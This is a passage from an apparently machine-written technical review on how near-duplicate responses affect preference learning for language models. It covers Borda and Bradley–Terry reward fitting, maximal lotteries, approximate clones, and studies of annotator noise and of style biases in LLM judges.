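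They also identify a condition under which IPO ranks responses correctly for any sampling distribution. Every three responses must have a majority order, say y, then z, then w, and y's win rate against w must be at least as high as both y's against z and z's against w. Bradley–Terry preferences always meet this condition, but the Paris preferences do not because their majorities form a cycle.

Even when copies don't change the order of the responses, they can change how strongly IPO favours one over another. Take three responses whose true Bradley–Terry rewards are 2, 1 and 0. With one text of each, the Borda scores of the top two differ by 0.20. As copies of the worst response accumulate, the difference shrinks towards 0.15, because both of the others beat it easily. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would recover a reward difference of 1 with or without the copies. *Preference learning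 made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves the related result that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the same unpenalised policy maximises the win rate against every possible opponent.

### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard method on text written by a language model. They had GPT-4o mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and also used it to simulate annotators of three types:

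- 40% really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and were very uninterested in food.
- 30% really liked food, were mildly interested in romance and were very uninterested in art.
- 30% really liked art, were mildly interested in food and were very uninterested in romance.

This is the same pattern of preferences as in the worked example, but with food and romance swapped. In the original dataset, each comparison used two topics drawn at random from food, art and romance. The second dataset added "restaurants" as a near-duplicate of food, which raised the expected share of food-related texts from a third to a half. The annotator types stayed the same, and each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

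The researchers turned the descriptions into numerical embeddings and trained a small neural network to score them, averaging the results over 20 training runs. Romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest once restaurants were added. The Borda calculation predicts this change, since art is the topic that beats food. When the researchers gave less weight to texts that closely resembled others, the average rewards barely changed.

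The experiment's agreement with the proof is informative because the experiment violates both of the proof's idealised assumptions. Each text appeared in only one comparison, and the network computed every score from shared parameters. The restaurant texts were also new descriptions, not copies of the food texts.

But the experiment used a single prompt, and the researchers chose the simulated annotators' preferences to resemble those in their proof. The instructions also forced each description to focus on one topic, and Procaccia and colleagues note that a plain request to describe Paris might produce more balanced answers. The experiment shows that the distortion can persist in a more realistic training setup, but the researchers draw no conclusion about how often clones cause trouble in practice.

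Copies can also benefit from chance, which is a separate problem. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies websites that rank language models by users' votes. It assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true and that all voters share the same underlying preferences, so unlimited votes would give the correct ranking. With limited votes, each copy of a model gets its own random results, and the developer can benefit from the luckiest copy.

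They cite an experiment in which researchers submitted identical copies of a model to one of these sites, Arena, and one copy ranked several places above another. The top model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, so a little luck could change a copy's rank. More votes would remove this advantage from luck, but they would not fix the Borda scores in the Paris example, which already use exact win rates.

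### Broad acceptability and frequency

Borda scores are also attractive because they favour answers many people find acceptable. In the five-person colour example, the maximal lottery gives blue all the probability, but Borda's rule gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five put blue last, so there is a reasonable case for red.

A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the same tendency in a fitted reward model. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number, but from 0.8 upwards, half the population valued it at twice its number and the other half valued it at 0. The average value rose throughout, but the Borda score dropped from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, where people started to disagree. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores.

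Whether this caution is good depends on what the disagreement is about. Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Borda scores then rank this information low, although it matters a great deal to the minority who need it. Halpern and colleagues mention the related criticism that rewarding broad acceptability can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the neglect of intense majority preferences among Borda's weaknesses.

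Borda's measure of broad acceptability also depends on the list of options. Red wins the colour example only because green is included; without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Each additional copy of green gives red five more points and blue only three, so red's lead can grow without limit even though we learn nothing new about red or blue. A developer who wants broadly acceptable answers therefore still has to decide which alternatives should count, and how much.

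How often a response occurs is sometimes meaningful. Zhang and Ranganath argue that an evaluation should respect both preferences and "prevalences", meaning how often each prompt, response and opponent occurs. They prove that only win rates against a chosen opponent distribution do so, possibly after an increasing transformation of each preference probability. Suppose a company wants to know how often users would prefer a new model's answers to those of its current model. If the current model writes about romance in 20 of every 22 responses, romance should make up 20 of every 22 opponents. Doing well against romance would then be a real advantage, and merging the 20 texts into one would misstate how often users prefer the new model.

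This argument takes the opponent distribution as given, so it does not justify using whatever mix of texts is in the comparison data. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants of an answer often reflects how developers sampled and filtered the texts as much as what people prefer. Nash learning, which Zhang and Ranganath also count as win-rate optimisation, trains the opponent too, so developers do not have to fix in advance how often it gives each response.

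## Are near-duplicate model responses clones in the social-choice sense?

Some near-duplicates are clones, but this depends on how annotators rank them against other responses, so similar wording is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Paris calculations assumed that every romance text had the same margins against food and art, but real paraphrases may have different margins.

Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group vote on where to have dinner, in which someone lists the two floors of a Chinese restaurant as separate options. The floors are clones because nobody cares much about the difference. But a diner who uses a wheelchair might rank the ground floor first, an Indian restaurant second and the upper floor last. The floors would then no longer be clones, even though they serve the same menu.

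Research on language models often conflates similarity between texts with similarity in how annotators value them. Halpern and colleagues define approximate clones using only the distance between texts. Procaccia and colleagues describe them as responses that are close together and that every annotator values similarly. In their mathematical model, they assume a cap on how much any annotator's reward can change per unit of distance between texts, so responses that are close enough must have similar rewards.

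### Five hard cases

Suppose 100 annotators have fixed rankings and the original romance text beats the food answer 55 to 45. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen when a model adds a second response.

| New response | Annotators who rank food between the two | New response against food | Kinds of clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance text with one synonym swapped | 0 | 55–45 | All three |
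| Same facts in a warmer tone | 12 | 55–45 | Equal margins and same majority |
| Same answer at twice the length | 12 | 63–37 | Same majority only |
| Copy with one wrong digit | 15 | 40–60 | None |
| Unrelated answer about parks | 0 | 55–45 | All three |

Responses that differ only by a synonym are the safest to treat as clones, and Procaccia and colleagues use a synonym swap as their example of an approximate clone. Even these responses may not be clones, since "cheap" and "inexpensive" leave different impressions of a hotel. Tideman's definition also becomes harder to meet as the list of responses grows, because even a tiny difference in value between two responses leaves room for another to rank between them.

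With the warmer version, six annotators switch from preferring food to preferring romance, and six switch the other way. These changes cancel, so the two texts are margin clones even though 12% of annotators rank food between them. Such changes may not cancel in other cases.

Ten annotators like the extra detail in the longer version and two find it tedious. The margin rises from 0.10 to 0.26, and only the direction of the majority stays the same. If ten had found it tedious and two had liked it, food would have won 53 to 47, and the texts would not be clones even under the loosest definition.

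The copy with a wrong digit might say that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1989 instead of 1889. In this example, fifteen people who preferred the romance text to the food text notice the mistake and change their minds. If nobody noticed, the two texts would be clones in every sense, because the definitions depend on annotators' judgments, not the facts. The lottery could then give the cluster's whole share to the false version if a few more people preferred it.

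The parks answer shares no text with the romance answer, but every annotator ranks the two next to each other. A cloning-consistent rule therefore treats them as versions of one answer, and adding the parks answer can take probability only from the romance answer. A reader who wanted variety would probably count them as two answers.

### Clones in real rankings

The best direct evidence comes from a deliberation experiment that Tessler and colleagues published in 2024. In groups of five, each person ranked four statements that a language model had written to reflect the group's opinions on topics such as climate change. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) analysed 2,581 of these sets of rankings. In 943 of them, or 36.5%, at least two statements were perfect clones, meaning that all five people ranked them next to each other. Random rankings of the same size produce such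 a pair 17.3% of the time.

Each set contains six pairs of statements, so the rate per pair is much lower. Perfect clones make up 1,240 of the 15,486 pairs (8%), compared with the 3% expected by chance. In another 18% of pairs, exactly one person separated the two statements, barely above the 16% expected by chance.

Delemazure uses two measures of how far a pair is from being perfect clones:

- The deletion measure, α, is the share of voters one would have to delete so that everyone left ranks the two next to each other.
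- The swap measure, β, is the average number of swaps between neighbouring candidates that each voter's ranking would need to bring the two together. This equals the average number of candidates ranked between them.

The measures can differ widely. In one of Delemazure's examples, ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine rank two particular candidates next to each other, but the tenth ranks one first and the other last. The deletion measure is 0.1, while the swap measure is 9.8. This pattern could arise if one of two near-duplicate responses contains an error that one annotator in ten notices.

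A small α also limits how far the margins can differ. Two responses' margins against an outsider differ only if some annotators rank the outsider between them. If 5% of annotators do so, the margins differ by at most 0.1. But equal margins do not imply a small α, as the warmer text showed.

The 36.5% should not be read as the rate at which paraphrases are clones. With only five people ranking each set, there are few chances for someone to disagree about a pair. People also often agreed on the whole ranking, which creates clones regardless of the statements' content. A ranking of four statements has three pairs of neighbours, so if all five people submit the same ranking, those three pairs are perfect clones. Delemazure notes that many of the sets were close to this. The analysis also did not measure how similar the statements' texts were. The statements in a set were often alike, since the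 model wrote them from the same opinions, but we can't tell whether the clones were the pairs with the most similar wording.

Delemazure's other data show that resemblance and clone status can each occur without the other. Of 48 figure skating competitions, 22 had perfect clones, because a handful of judges largely agreed about which skaters were better. Finishing next to each other doesn't make two skaters duplicates. None of 1,070 Scottish local elections had perfect clones, although parties often put up several candidates in the same election. Resemblance still mattered, since two candidates separated by at most 20% of voters belonged to the same party 99.4% of the time. But each election had dozens to thousands of complete ballots, and at least one voter separated every pair of candidates.

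### Noisy choices

If enough people rank two identical texts, the texts will fail a test that requires them to be adjacent in every ranking. Suppose an annotator values two copies of the romance text equally and would choose food over either copy 10 times in 11. In the version of the Bradley–Terry model that covers whole rankings, each text gets its own random error, and food lands between the two copies about 15% of the time. The probability that every annotator keeps the copies together is 44% with five such annotators and less than one in ten million with 100.

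Despite the noise, both copies have the same expected margin against food, -0.82, because each beats it with probability 1/11. Averaging over more annotators brings the two estimated margins closer together, but each additional ranking is another chance for the copies not to be adjacent.

Annotators' choices are noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the comparisons were equally noisy and there were no ties, people would have picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time.

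But some inconsistency is not random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, separate ordinary variation in people's choices from variation that follows surface wording or the order of presentation. They examined harmfulness ratings, from 0 to 100, that people had given to pairs of requests with the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version of it 0.

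These were ratings of prompts, not choices between responses. One person's change of mind could be noise or an effect of the wording, but the averages distinguish the two. The changes cancel if as many people favour the first wording as the second, and the margins can then stay equal. If most changes go in one direction, the wording itself has an effect, which more data will make clearer.

### How much do wording, length and format matter?

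Most controlled experiments on style show judges two versions of an answer and ask which is better. These experiments don't directly test whether the versions are clones, because everyone could prefer the long version to the short one and still rank them next to each other. But a head-to-head preference is still a sign that they may not be clones. If all annotators follow the same Bradley–Terry model and 60% choose the long version over the short one, the long version beats any opponent that ties with the short version by a margin of 0.2.

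Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that mainly one feature changed. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority view with the choices of reward models and LLM judges (language models that compare answers). Reward models chose an answer formatted as a list over ordinary prose 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed. But people chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, while LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

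Reformatting an answer as a list comes closest to changing only its form. Lengthening an answer also changes its content, at least in the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print. There, a sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so a judge who prefers the longer version may want the extra information.

*Judging the Judges* (2026), a smaller study, found a weaker human preference for formatting. Two annotators compared 30 pairs of answers, each with one in plain prose and one in markdown (headings, bold text and lists). They chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which is too close to half to show a clear preference in such a small sample. Four of five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

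Paraphrasing can make a text more attractive. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that human raters favoured a language model's paraphrases of scientific texts over the originals, most strongly for clarity and excitement, but preferred the original for a substantial portion of the texts. A developer therefore can't correct for the effect of paraphrasing by making the same fixed adjustment for every text.

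Data from public voting sites are closer to the comparison we want, since the answers there meet many different opponents. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studies French-language votes on Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. Its main estimates use 127,092 votes and account for which model wrote each answer and for other features of the answer's style. The last column converts the change in odds into the margin it would produce in an otherwise even contest.

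| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds of winning | Margin from an even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +8.3% | 0.04 |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 0.05 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 0.08 |

These effects are modest associations and may not be causal. Longer answers may win because they are more complete, and answers that use more bold text also tend to contain more lists. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but that the adjusted ranking was not clearly a better measure of ability. The leaderboard site Arena.ai has adjusted for style by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

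Model judges differ in whether they prefer longer responses. Three LLM judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) favoured longer responses by 6 to 11 percentage points, while a trained reward model showed no significant preference for them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), model judges ranked medical answers that were twice as long 1.3 places higher on average. Neither result holds content fixed, so they don't isolate the effect of length.

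These differences between judges matter for Nash learning because the margins in its game come from a learned preference model. Two paraphrases may be margin clones for people but not for that model. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which are a related kind of model, on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. When they used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase the prompt and both responses, a reward model with standard training picked the better response less often, by 5 percentage points on ordinary chat and 12 on safety questions. Some paraphrases may have altered the meaning. However, the fall in accuracy understates how many choices changed, since some changes will have corrected earlier mistakes.

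### A test for two paraphrases

A developer can test whether two paraphrases are margin clones by comparing each with the same opponents. For two romance texts, these would include the food and art answers. Annotators see each text against each opponent in random order, and the developer checks whether both texts have the same margin against each opponent. The developer doesn't need to compare the paraphrases with each other, because that result affects only how they share probability.

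The number of comparisons needed is large. Each comparison contributes +1 or -1 to a margin, so a margin estimated from n comparisons has a standard error of at most 1/√n. The difference between two independent margins has a standard error of up to √(2/n). For a difference of 0.1 to be significant at the 95% level, it must equal 1.96 standard errors:

n = 2 × 1.96² / 0.1² ≈ 770

That is 770 comparisons for each paraphrase-opponent pair, or about 3,080 for two paraphrases and two opponents. Detecting a difference of 0.05, about the size of the association with bold text, takes four times as many.

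Even then, the test would miss a true difference of 0.1 about half the time. Detecting it 90% of the time takes about 2,100 comparisons of each paraphrase with each opponent. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, warns that evaluations often miss real differences because they have too few judgments. Lee also finds that ties are concentrated in close contests. Discarding ties makes margins look larger than they are, so annotators should be able to report a tie, which counts as zero.

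To claim that two texts are clones, the developer needs evidence that the difference between their margins is small. Failing to detect a difference is not enough. The developer can set a tolerance, say 0.1, and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie between -0.1 and 0.1. With 770 comparisons, the interval extends about 0.1 on either side of the estimate, so it would fall within the tolerance only if the estimated difference were almost exactly zero. With 2,100 comparisons, two texts with equal margins would pass about 80% of the time against any one opponent.

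Asking the same annotators about both paraphrases can reduce the number of annotators needed. If only 12% of them choose differently when the wording changes, about 185 annotators per opponent are enough to make a difference of 0.1 between the two margins significant. Their paired answers also show how many people rank the opponent between the paraphrases, which can't be calculated from the margins alone. Putting other tasks between the two comparisons helps, because annotators who recognise the response may repeat their earlier choice.

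The opponents should include some that are about as good as the paraphrases. Suppose one paraphrase beats such an opponent 55% of the time and the other beats it 50% of the time. Their margins against that opponent differ by 0.1. Against a poor answer that the weaker paraphrase beats 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that their margins differ by less than 0.02. A test with only poor opponents would therefore make many unequal texts look like clones.

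With a learned preference model, the developer can compute the win probability of each paraphrase against each opponent and compare these probabilities directly, without sampling, even for thousands of texts. This shows whether the paraphrases are clones in the game that Nash learning solves. Only human comparisons can show whether the people whose preferences the model learned would treat the paraphrases the same way.

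Exact copies need no testing to count as margin clones, as long as the order of presentation is random. A paraphrase is only a near-duplicate until comparisons show that its margins match the original's within a stated tolerance, for a given group of annotators and against the opponents that could receive probability. It can then be called a clone, but the match may not hold against a new opponent or for a different group of annotators.

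## What happens when clones are only approximate?

Maximal lotteries are fully protected against exact clones, but real paraphrases match each other's margins only within some tolerance. Halpern and colleagues point out that an approximate clone can change a maximal lottery no matter how close the approximation is. It can even move all the probability from one answer to another. This happens only when the leading answers are nearly tied, so annotators as a whole lose little, but it can completely change what a model writes.

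### How two annotators can change the answer

Suppose 200 annotators compare a food answer a with an art answer b, and a wins by 101 to 99. Its margin is only 0.01, but the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. The model then writes b′, a new version of b. Of the annotators, 99 rank both art answers above a and 99 rank both below it. The other two rank b′ first, a second and b last, so b′ beats a by 101 to 99.

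What happens to the food answer now depends on which art text people prefer:

| Preference between the art texts | a (food) | b (art) | b′ (art) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b′ beats b by 101 to 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b and b′ tie | 0 | at most 1/2 | the rest |
| b beats b′ by 101 to 99 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b beats b′ by 120 to 80 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

In the first row, b′ is a Condorcet winner. In the last two rows, the majorities form a cycle, and a's weight is proportional to the margin between b and b′.

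With exact clones, a preference between two wordings affects only how they share their cluster's probability, but here it also determines the probability of a response outside the cluster. If two annotators who preferred b′ to b reverse that preference, the first row becomes the third and the food answer's probability rises from 0 to 1/3, although nobody has changed their opinion of the food answer.

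A larger population does not help. With 20,000 annotators, 9,999 could rank both art texts above a, 9,999 could rank both below it, and two could again put a in between. If the two art texts are also only two votes apart, all the margins are 0.0001 and the lottery is the same as in the first or third row, because a maximal lottery depends only on the relative sizes of the margins.

Other small changes can have the same effect. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives an example with three language models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. Every margin within a group is 0.6. If 51% of users are English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. If 49% are English speakers, model 3 beats model 1 by 0.012, and models 1 and 3 each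 get probability 0.495.

Margins this small are also hard to measure. Distinguishing a margin of 0.01 from zero at the 95% level takes about 38,400 comparisons (1.96² / 0.01²). With fewer, chance can easily decide which answer appears ahead. Even two identical texts will usually have slightly different estimated margins if annotators judge them separately, so exact clones become approximate ones in the sampled data.

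### What stays stable

Although the probabilities can jump, the old lottery never becomes much worse than the new one. Let e be the largest difference between the margins of b′ and b against any outsider. If b′ were an exact clone of b, there would be a maximal lottery in which every outsider kept its old probability. By definition, that lottery would have an expected margin of at least zero against every response. Using the real margins of b′ changes each individual margin by at most e. Since an expected margin is an average of individual margins, it also falls by at most e, so the lottery loses to no response by more than e.

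*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* uses the same averaging step to prove a more general bound. If each entry of the margin matrix changes by at most e, each lottery's worst expected margin also changes by at most e.

In the example with 200 annotators, b loses to a by 0.01 and b′ beats a by 0.01, so e is 0.02. A model that kept returning a would lose to b′ by only 0.01. No margin in the first three rows of the table is larger than 0.01, so every mixture of the three texts is within 0.01 of being maximal. A program that stops once no response beats its lottery by more than 0.01 could return any of these mixtures.

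Liu and colleagues computed 127 such near-solutions in their game between prompts and language models, besides the equilibrium that their method selects. Each had an exploitability (a measure of how much players could gain by changing strategy) of at most 0.01, and each led to different ratings of the models. However, they searched for equilibria with different ratings, and their game has three players, so it can also have many exact equilibria.

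People may care a lot about which answer they get even when the margin is small. A vote of 101 to 99 may come from a population that is indifferent, or from one that disagrees bitterly about a political question. In the second case, switching from a to b′ satisfies one half of the population instead of the other. The bound limits the loss for the population as a whole, but not for any group within it.

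Outsiders' probabilities also stay close to their original values if the copy is close enough and the original lottery was unique. Suppose e shrinks to zero along a series of copies, and take a maximal lottery for each. Expected margins vary continuously with the probabilities and the individual margins, so any limit of these lotteries has a nonnegative expected margin against every response in the game with an exact clone. The limit is therefore maximal in that game. Because the original lottery was unique, cloning-consistency gives every outsider its original probability in the limit, so the outsiders' probabilities approach those values as e shrinks. The split within the cluster may still change abruptly, as it can with exact clones.

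How close the copy must be depends on the responses. If a Condorcet winner beats every other response by a margin of at least m, adding a copy with e below m leaves all outsiders' probabilities unchanged, because a copy of a losing response still loses to the winner and a copy of the winner still beats every outsider. This guarantee does not apply in the example, where m is 0.01 and e is 0.02. For a paraphrase test with a tolerance of 0.1, it applies only if the winner gets more than 55% of the votes against every other response.

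### Two definitions of robustness

Two published definitions of robustness to approximate clones apply to methods that learn rewards. Both start with a permitted change in the rewards, δ, and require a distance ε that limits the effect of adding a text within ε of an existing one. The addition must change no existing reward by more than δ, and the two texts must receive rewards within δ of each other. The definitions differ in when ε must be chosen.

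Procaccia and colleagues allow ε to depend on the set of candidates, while Halpern and colleagues impose the stronger condition that a single ε must work for every finite set of candidates.

Both definitions need changes before they apply to a lottery. We can't require two versions of an answer to have similar probabilities, because a maximal lottery may give one exact clone all the probability and the other none. The natural requirement is that no other response's probability changes by more than δ.

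Procaccia and colleagues assume that no annotator's reward changes by more than K per unit of distance, so texts that are close together have similar margins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, changing a reward by t changes a win probability by at most t/4, and therefore a margin by at most t/2. Two texts at distance ε thus have margins within Kε/2 of each other.

If ε can depend on the candidates, maximal lotteries meet this requirement for every set with a unique maximal lottery, by the continuity argument above. They fail it for some sets with ties, no matter which of the tied lotteries is chosen. Suppose a and b tie exactly and a program gives probability at least 1/2 to a. If a near-copy of b is added that beats both by a tiny margin, it gets all the probability, so a's probability falls by at least 1/2. If the program favours b instead, a near-copy of a does the same to b.

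For maximal lotteries, no single ε works for every set, even without ties. For any ε, some pair of answers is so nearly tied that a copy within distance ε can reverse the result.

Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails both definitions for a different reason. Even an exact copy changes the rewards, so the distortion remains however close the copy is. When the maximal lottery is unique, the change in outsiders' probabilities disappears as the copy gets closer to exact. A weighted fit that gives less weight to texts in crowded regions can also be robust. Procaccia and colleagues prove this for a tolerance that depends on the candidates, while Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for a tolerance that does not.

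A developer may want to treat texts as duplicates when they are closer than some threshold. For a single prompt with known margins and a unique maximal lottery, a safe threshold exists. But no threshold is safe for all prompts, because some prompts will have answers that are more nearly tied than the threshold allows for.

### A slightly better romance text

When the answers are not so close, approximate clones have milder effects. Take the Paris example, with romance's margin over food rounded to 0.10 and the other two margins to 0.28. Now add a second romance text, c′, which ties with the original text c and also loses to art by 0.28, but does better than c against food:

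| Margin of c′ over food | Food | Art | Romance, all on the better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (exact clone) | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.42, however divided |
| 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Improving the new romance text by 0.05 against food moves about 0.06 of the probability to art. Romance as a whole loses probability even though its new text is better, because the lottery offsets the stronger result against food by giving more probability to art, which beats romance.

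These changes are small because the margins are fairly large. If all the original margins were ten times smaller, an improvement of 0.005 would have the same effect as 0.05 does here.

The preference between the romance texts matters here too. The row for 0.15 holds if c′ beats c, ties with it, or loses to it by less than 0.05. If c beats c′ by more than 0.05, c′ gets no probability and the original lottery remains. Art's probability therefore drops from 0.21 to 0.15 when c's margin over c′ falls below 0.05. This drop is smaller when c′ performs more like c against food.

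### Copies that are worse

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proves that weaker copies do no harm under robust lotteries, which maximise the worst expected margin over a set of possible margin matrices. The ordinary maximal lottery is the special case with a single matrix. The theorem requires that the copy do no better than the original against any response, including the original.

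The proof moves any probability on the copy to the original, which cannot lower the lottery's worst expected margin because the original does at least as well against every opponent. The resulting lottery is also optimal without the copy, so every solution of the larger game corresponds to a solution of the smaller one. If the smaller game has a unique solution, adding the copy therefore leaves the probabilities of all other responses unchanged.

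A near-duplicate that introduces an error is less worrying than one that improves on the original. A romance text with a wrong date is harmless if the mistake only loses it votes. A longer version that wins more votes against some opponents may change the probabilities of other answers, even if most people would call it the same answer.

The guarantee fails if the copy does better than the original in even one comparison. Suppose c′ beats food by only 0.05, half of c's margin, but annotators prefer c′ to c by more than 0.05. The maximal lottery then gives probability to c′ instead of c, and art's probability falls from 0.15 to 0.08.

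Estimated margins will often produce such exceptions. Suppose annotators separately judge two identical romance texts, an original and a new copy, against food and art, and also compare the two with each other. If we ignore ties, the copy has an even chance of looking better than the original in each of the three comparisons, so the chance that it looks no better in any of them is one in eight.

Hedging against uncertain margins makes the lottery less sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Suppose the estimated margin of a over b is 0.01 and the true margin could be up to 0.05 higher or lower. The robust lottery gives a probability 0.6 and b probability 0.4. If the estimate changes to -0.01, these probabilities swap, whereas an ordinary maximal lottery would move all the probability from a to b.

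However, this kind of hedging can make the number of copies matter again. If a and b have an estimated margin of zero with the same uncertainty, the robust lottery gives each one half. If we add b′, again with estimated margins of zero, and let every margin vary independently, including the one between b and b′, the robust lottery gives each text one third. The theorem doesn't apply because b′ beats b in some of the possible matrices. A developer who knows b and b′ are identical would have to build that knowledge into the set of matrices.

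### When one annotator separates the clones

Delemazure studies the same problem with full rankings and measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who rank another candidate between them. His main requirement is that removing either of two approximate clones should not change which other candidates win, and that the remaining clone should win if and only if at least one of the two won before. He proves that no rule that follows the majority between two candidates can guarantee this, however small that share is.

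The proof uses three candidates and an odd number of voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| k | x, y, z |
| k | z, y, x |
| 1 | x, z, y |

Everyone ranks y next to z, so these two are perfect clones. Only the last voter separates x from y, so these two are approximate clones, and the approximation improves as k grows. Whichever candidate wins, the requirement leads to a contradiction:

- If x wins, y should win after x leaves, but z beats y by one vote.
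- If y wins, z should win after y leaves, but x beats z by one vote.
- If z wins, y should win after z leaves, but x beats y by one vote.

A maximal lottery gives x probability 1, and gives z probability 1 if x is removed. The theorem also applies if we ignore the exact probabilities and consider only which responses get positive probability, because with two responses and no tie, only the majority's choice does.

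The requirement may be too strict, as Delemazure acknowledges. A few voters may rank the winner first and its approximate clone last, so it is not obvious that the clone should win if the winner is removed. His weaker requirement is that at least one of the two can be removed without changing which other candidates win or whether the pair contains a winner.

With at least four candidates, instant-runoff voting (the single-winner form of the single transferable vote), ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, another method based on margins, fail even this condition. With three candidates and a single winner, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always satisfy it, and instant-runoff voting satisfies it if at most a third of voters separate the pair.

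Maximal lotteries can fail the weaker requirement with only three responses. In the example with 200 annotators, suppose b beats b′ by two votes, so that each response gets probability one third. Removing b′ raises the probability of response a to 1, whereas removing b lowers it to 0. Only two annotators, or 1%, separate the art texts. This cannot happen when there is a Condorcet winner, because at least one of the two clones is then not the winner, and removing it leaves the lottery unchanged.

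Delemazure suggests studying randomised rules under a limit on how much a candidate's probability can change, where the limit depends on how close the clones are to perfect. Maximal lotteries cannot satisfy such a limit if it shrinks to zero as the clones approach perfection. In the first row of the table, with 200 annotators, a's probability falls from 1 to 0 when b′ is added, and the same can happen when two annotators in 20,000 separate b from b′. The example also shows that no other method that always gives a Condorcet winner probability 1 can satisfy such a limit.

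Random dictatorship does limit the effect of removing one of two near-clones. Removal changes the top choice only of voters who ranked that clone first, and if they ranked the other clone second, their support stays within the pair. The other candidates' total probability can therefore rise by at most the share of voters who rank someone between the two clones. If 1% of voters do, the rise is at most 0.01. However, random dictatorship often doesn't return the majority's choice.

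### How often near-clones change the result

Outside constructed examples, rules that ignore perfect clones usually cope well with approximate ones too. Delemazure tested four rules on the five-person rankings from the deliberation experiment. The figures are the shares of pairs for which each rule met the stricter requirement:

| Rule | Perfect clones | One person in five separates them | All pairs |
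|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ranked pairs | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Borda | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Plurality | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

The original table's caption labels these figures as rates of breaking the requirement, but they must be rates of satisfying it. Instant-runoff voting provably never breaks the requirement for perfect clones, and its figure there is 1. The accompanying text also treats higher figures as better.

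Instant runoff and ranked pairs keep their advantage over Borda when one voter separates the pair. These 2,751 pairs were not especially close to clones, since two candidates' margins can differ by as much as 0.4 when a fifth of voters separate them. In the Scottish local elections, the corresponding rates were 0.94 for instant runoff and ranked pairs and 0.84 for Borda and plurality.

Ranked pairs met the weaker requirement for 96% of the pairs that one person separated. So in most of the cases where it failed the stricter requirement, one of the two statements could still be removed without changing the result. This fits the theorem about weaker copies, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

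Delemazure did not test maximal lotteries. Maximal lotteries choose the same winner as ranked pairs whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so the two methods probably behave alike in many of these small elections. They differ when the majorities form a cycle. In that case, the lottery spreads its probability over several texts, and removing one text can change several probabilities at once.

In their game between prompts and language models, Liu and colleagues added up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. They added random noise of up to ±0.01 to the payoffs, which otherwise ranged from -1 to 1. The Elo rankings became steadily more distorted, while the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually.

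The similarity measure probably contributed little to this result. With the reported formula and settings, noise of this size brings the similarity score of two near-copies close to zero, so the method treated them as different prompts. The stability must then have come mostly from the equilibrium itself.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about maximal lotteries because it copied prompts instead of responses, used a game with three players, and produced ratings instead of probabilities. Ratings can be much more stable than probabilities. When b′ takes all the probability from a in the example with 200 annotators, a's expected margin against the lottery falls only from 0 to -0.01. But the rating of a weaker answer can still jump. If it loses to a by 0.9 and to b′ by 0.1, its rating would rise from -0.9 to -0.1, although no annotator had changed their opinion of it.

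## How does the model that writes the candidates limit what can be chosen?

In language-model training, a voting rule can only choose among the candidate answers a model generates. Cloning-consistency prevents an answer from gaining an advantage by appearing many times, but it doesn't let the rule choose an answer the model never generated, even one that most annotators would prefer to all the others.

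### Three sets of candidates

The "candidates" for a prompt could be any of three sets, each contained in the one before:

- every possible response
- the responses that the model has a realistic chance of writing
- the responses that developers sample from the model and compare

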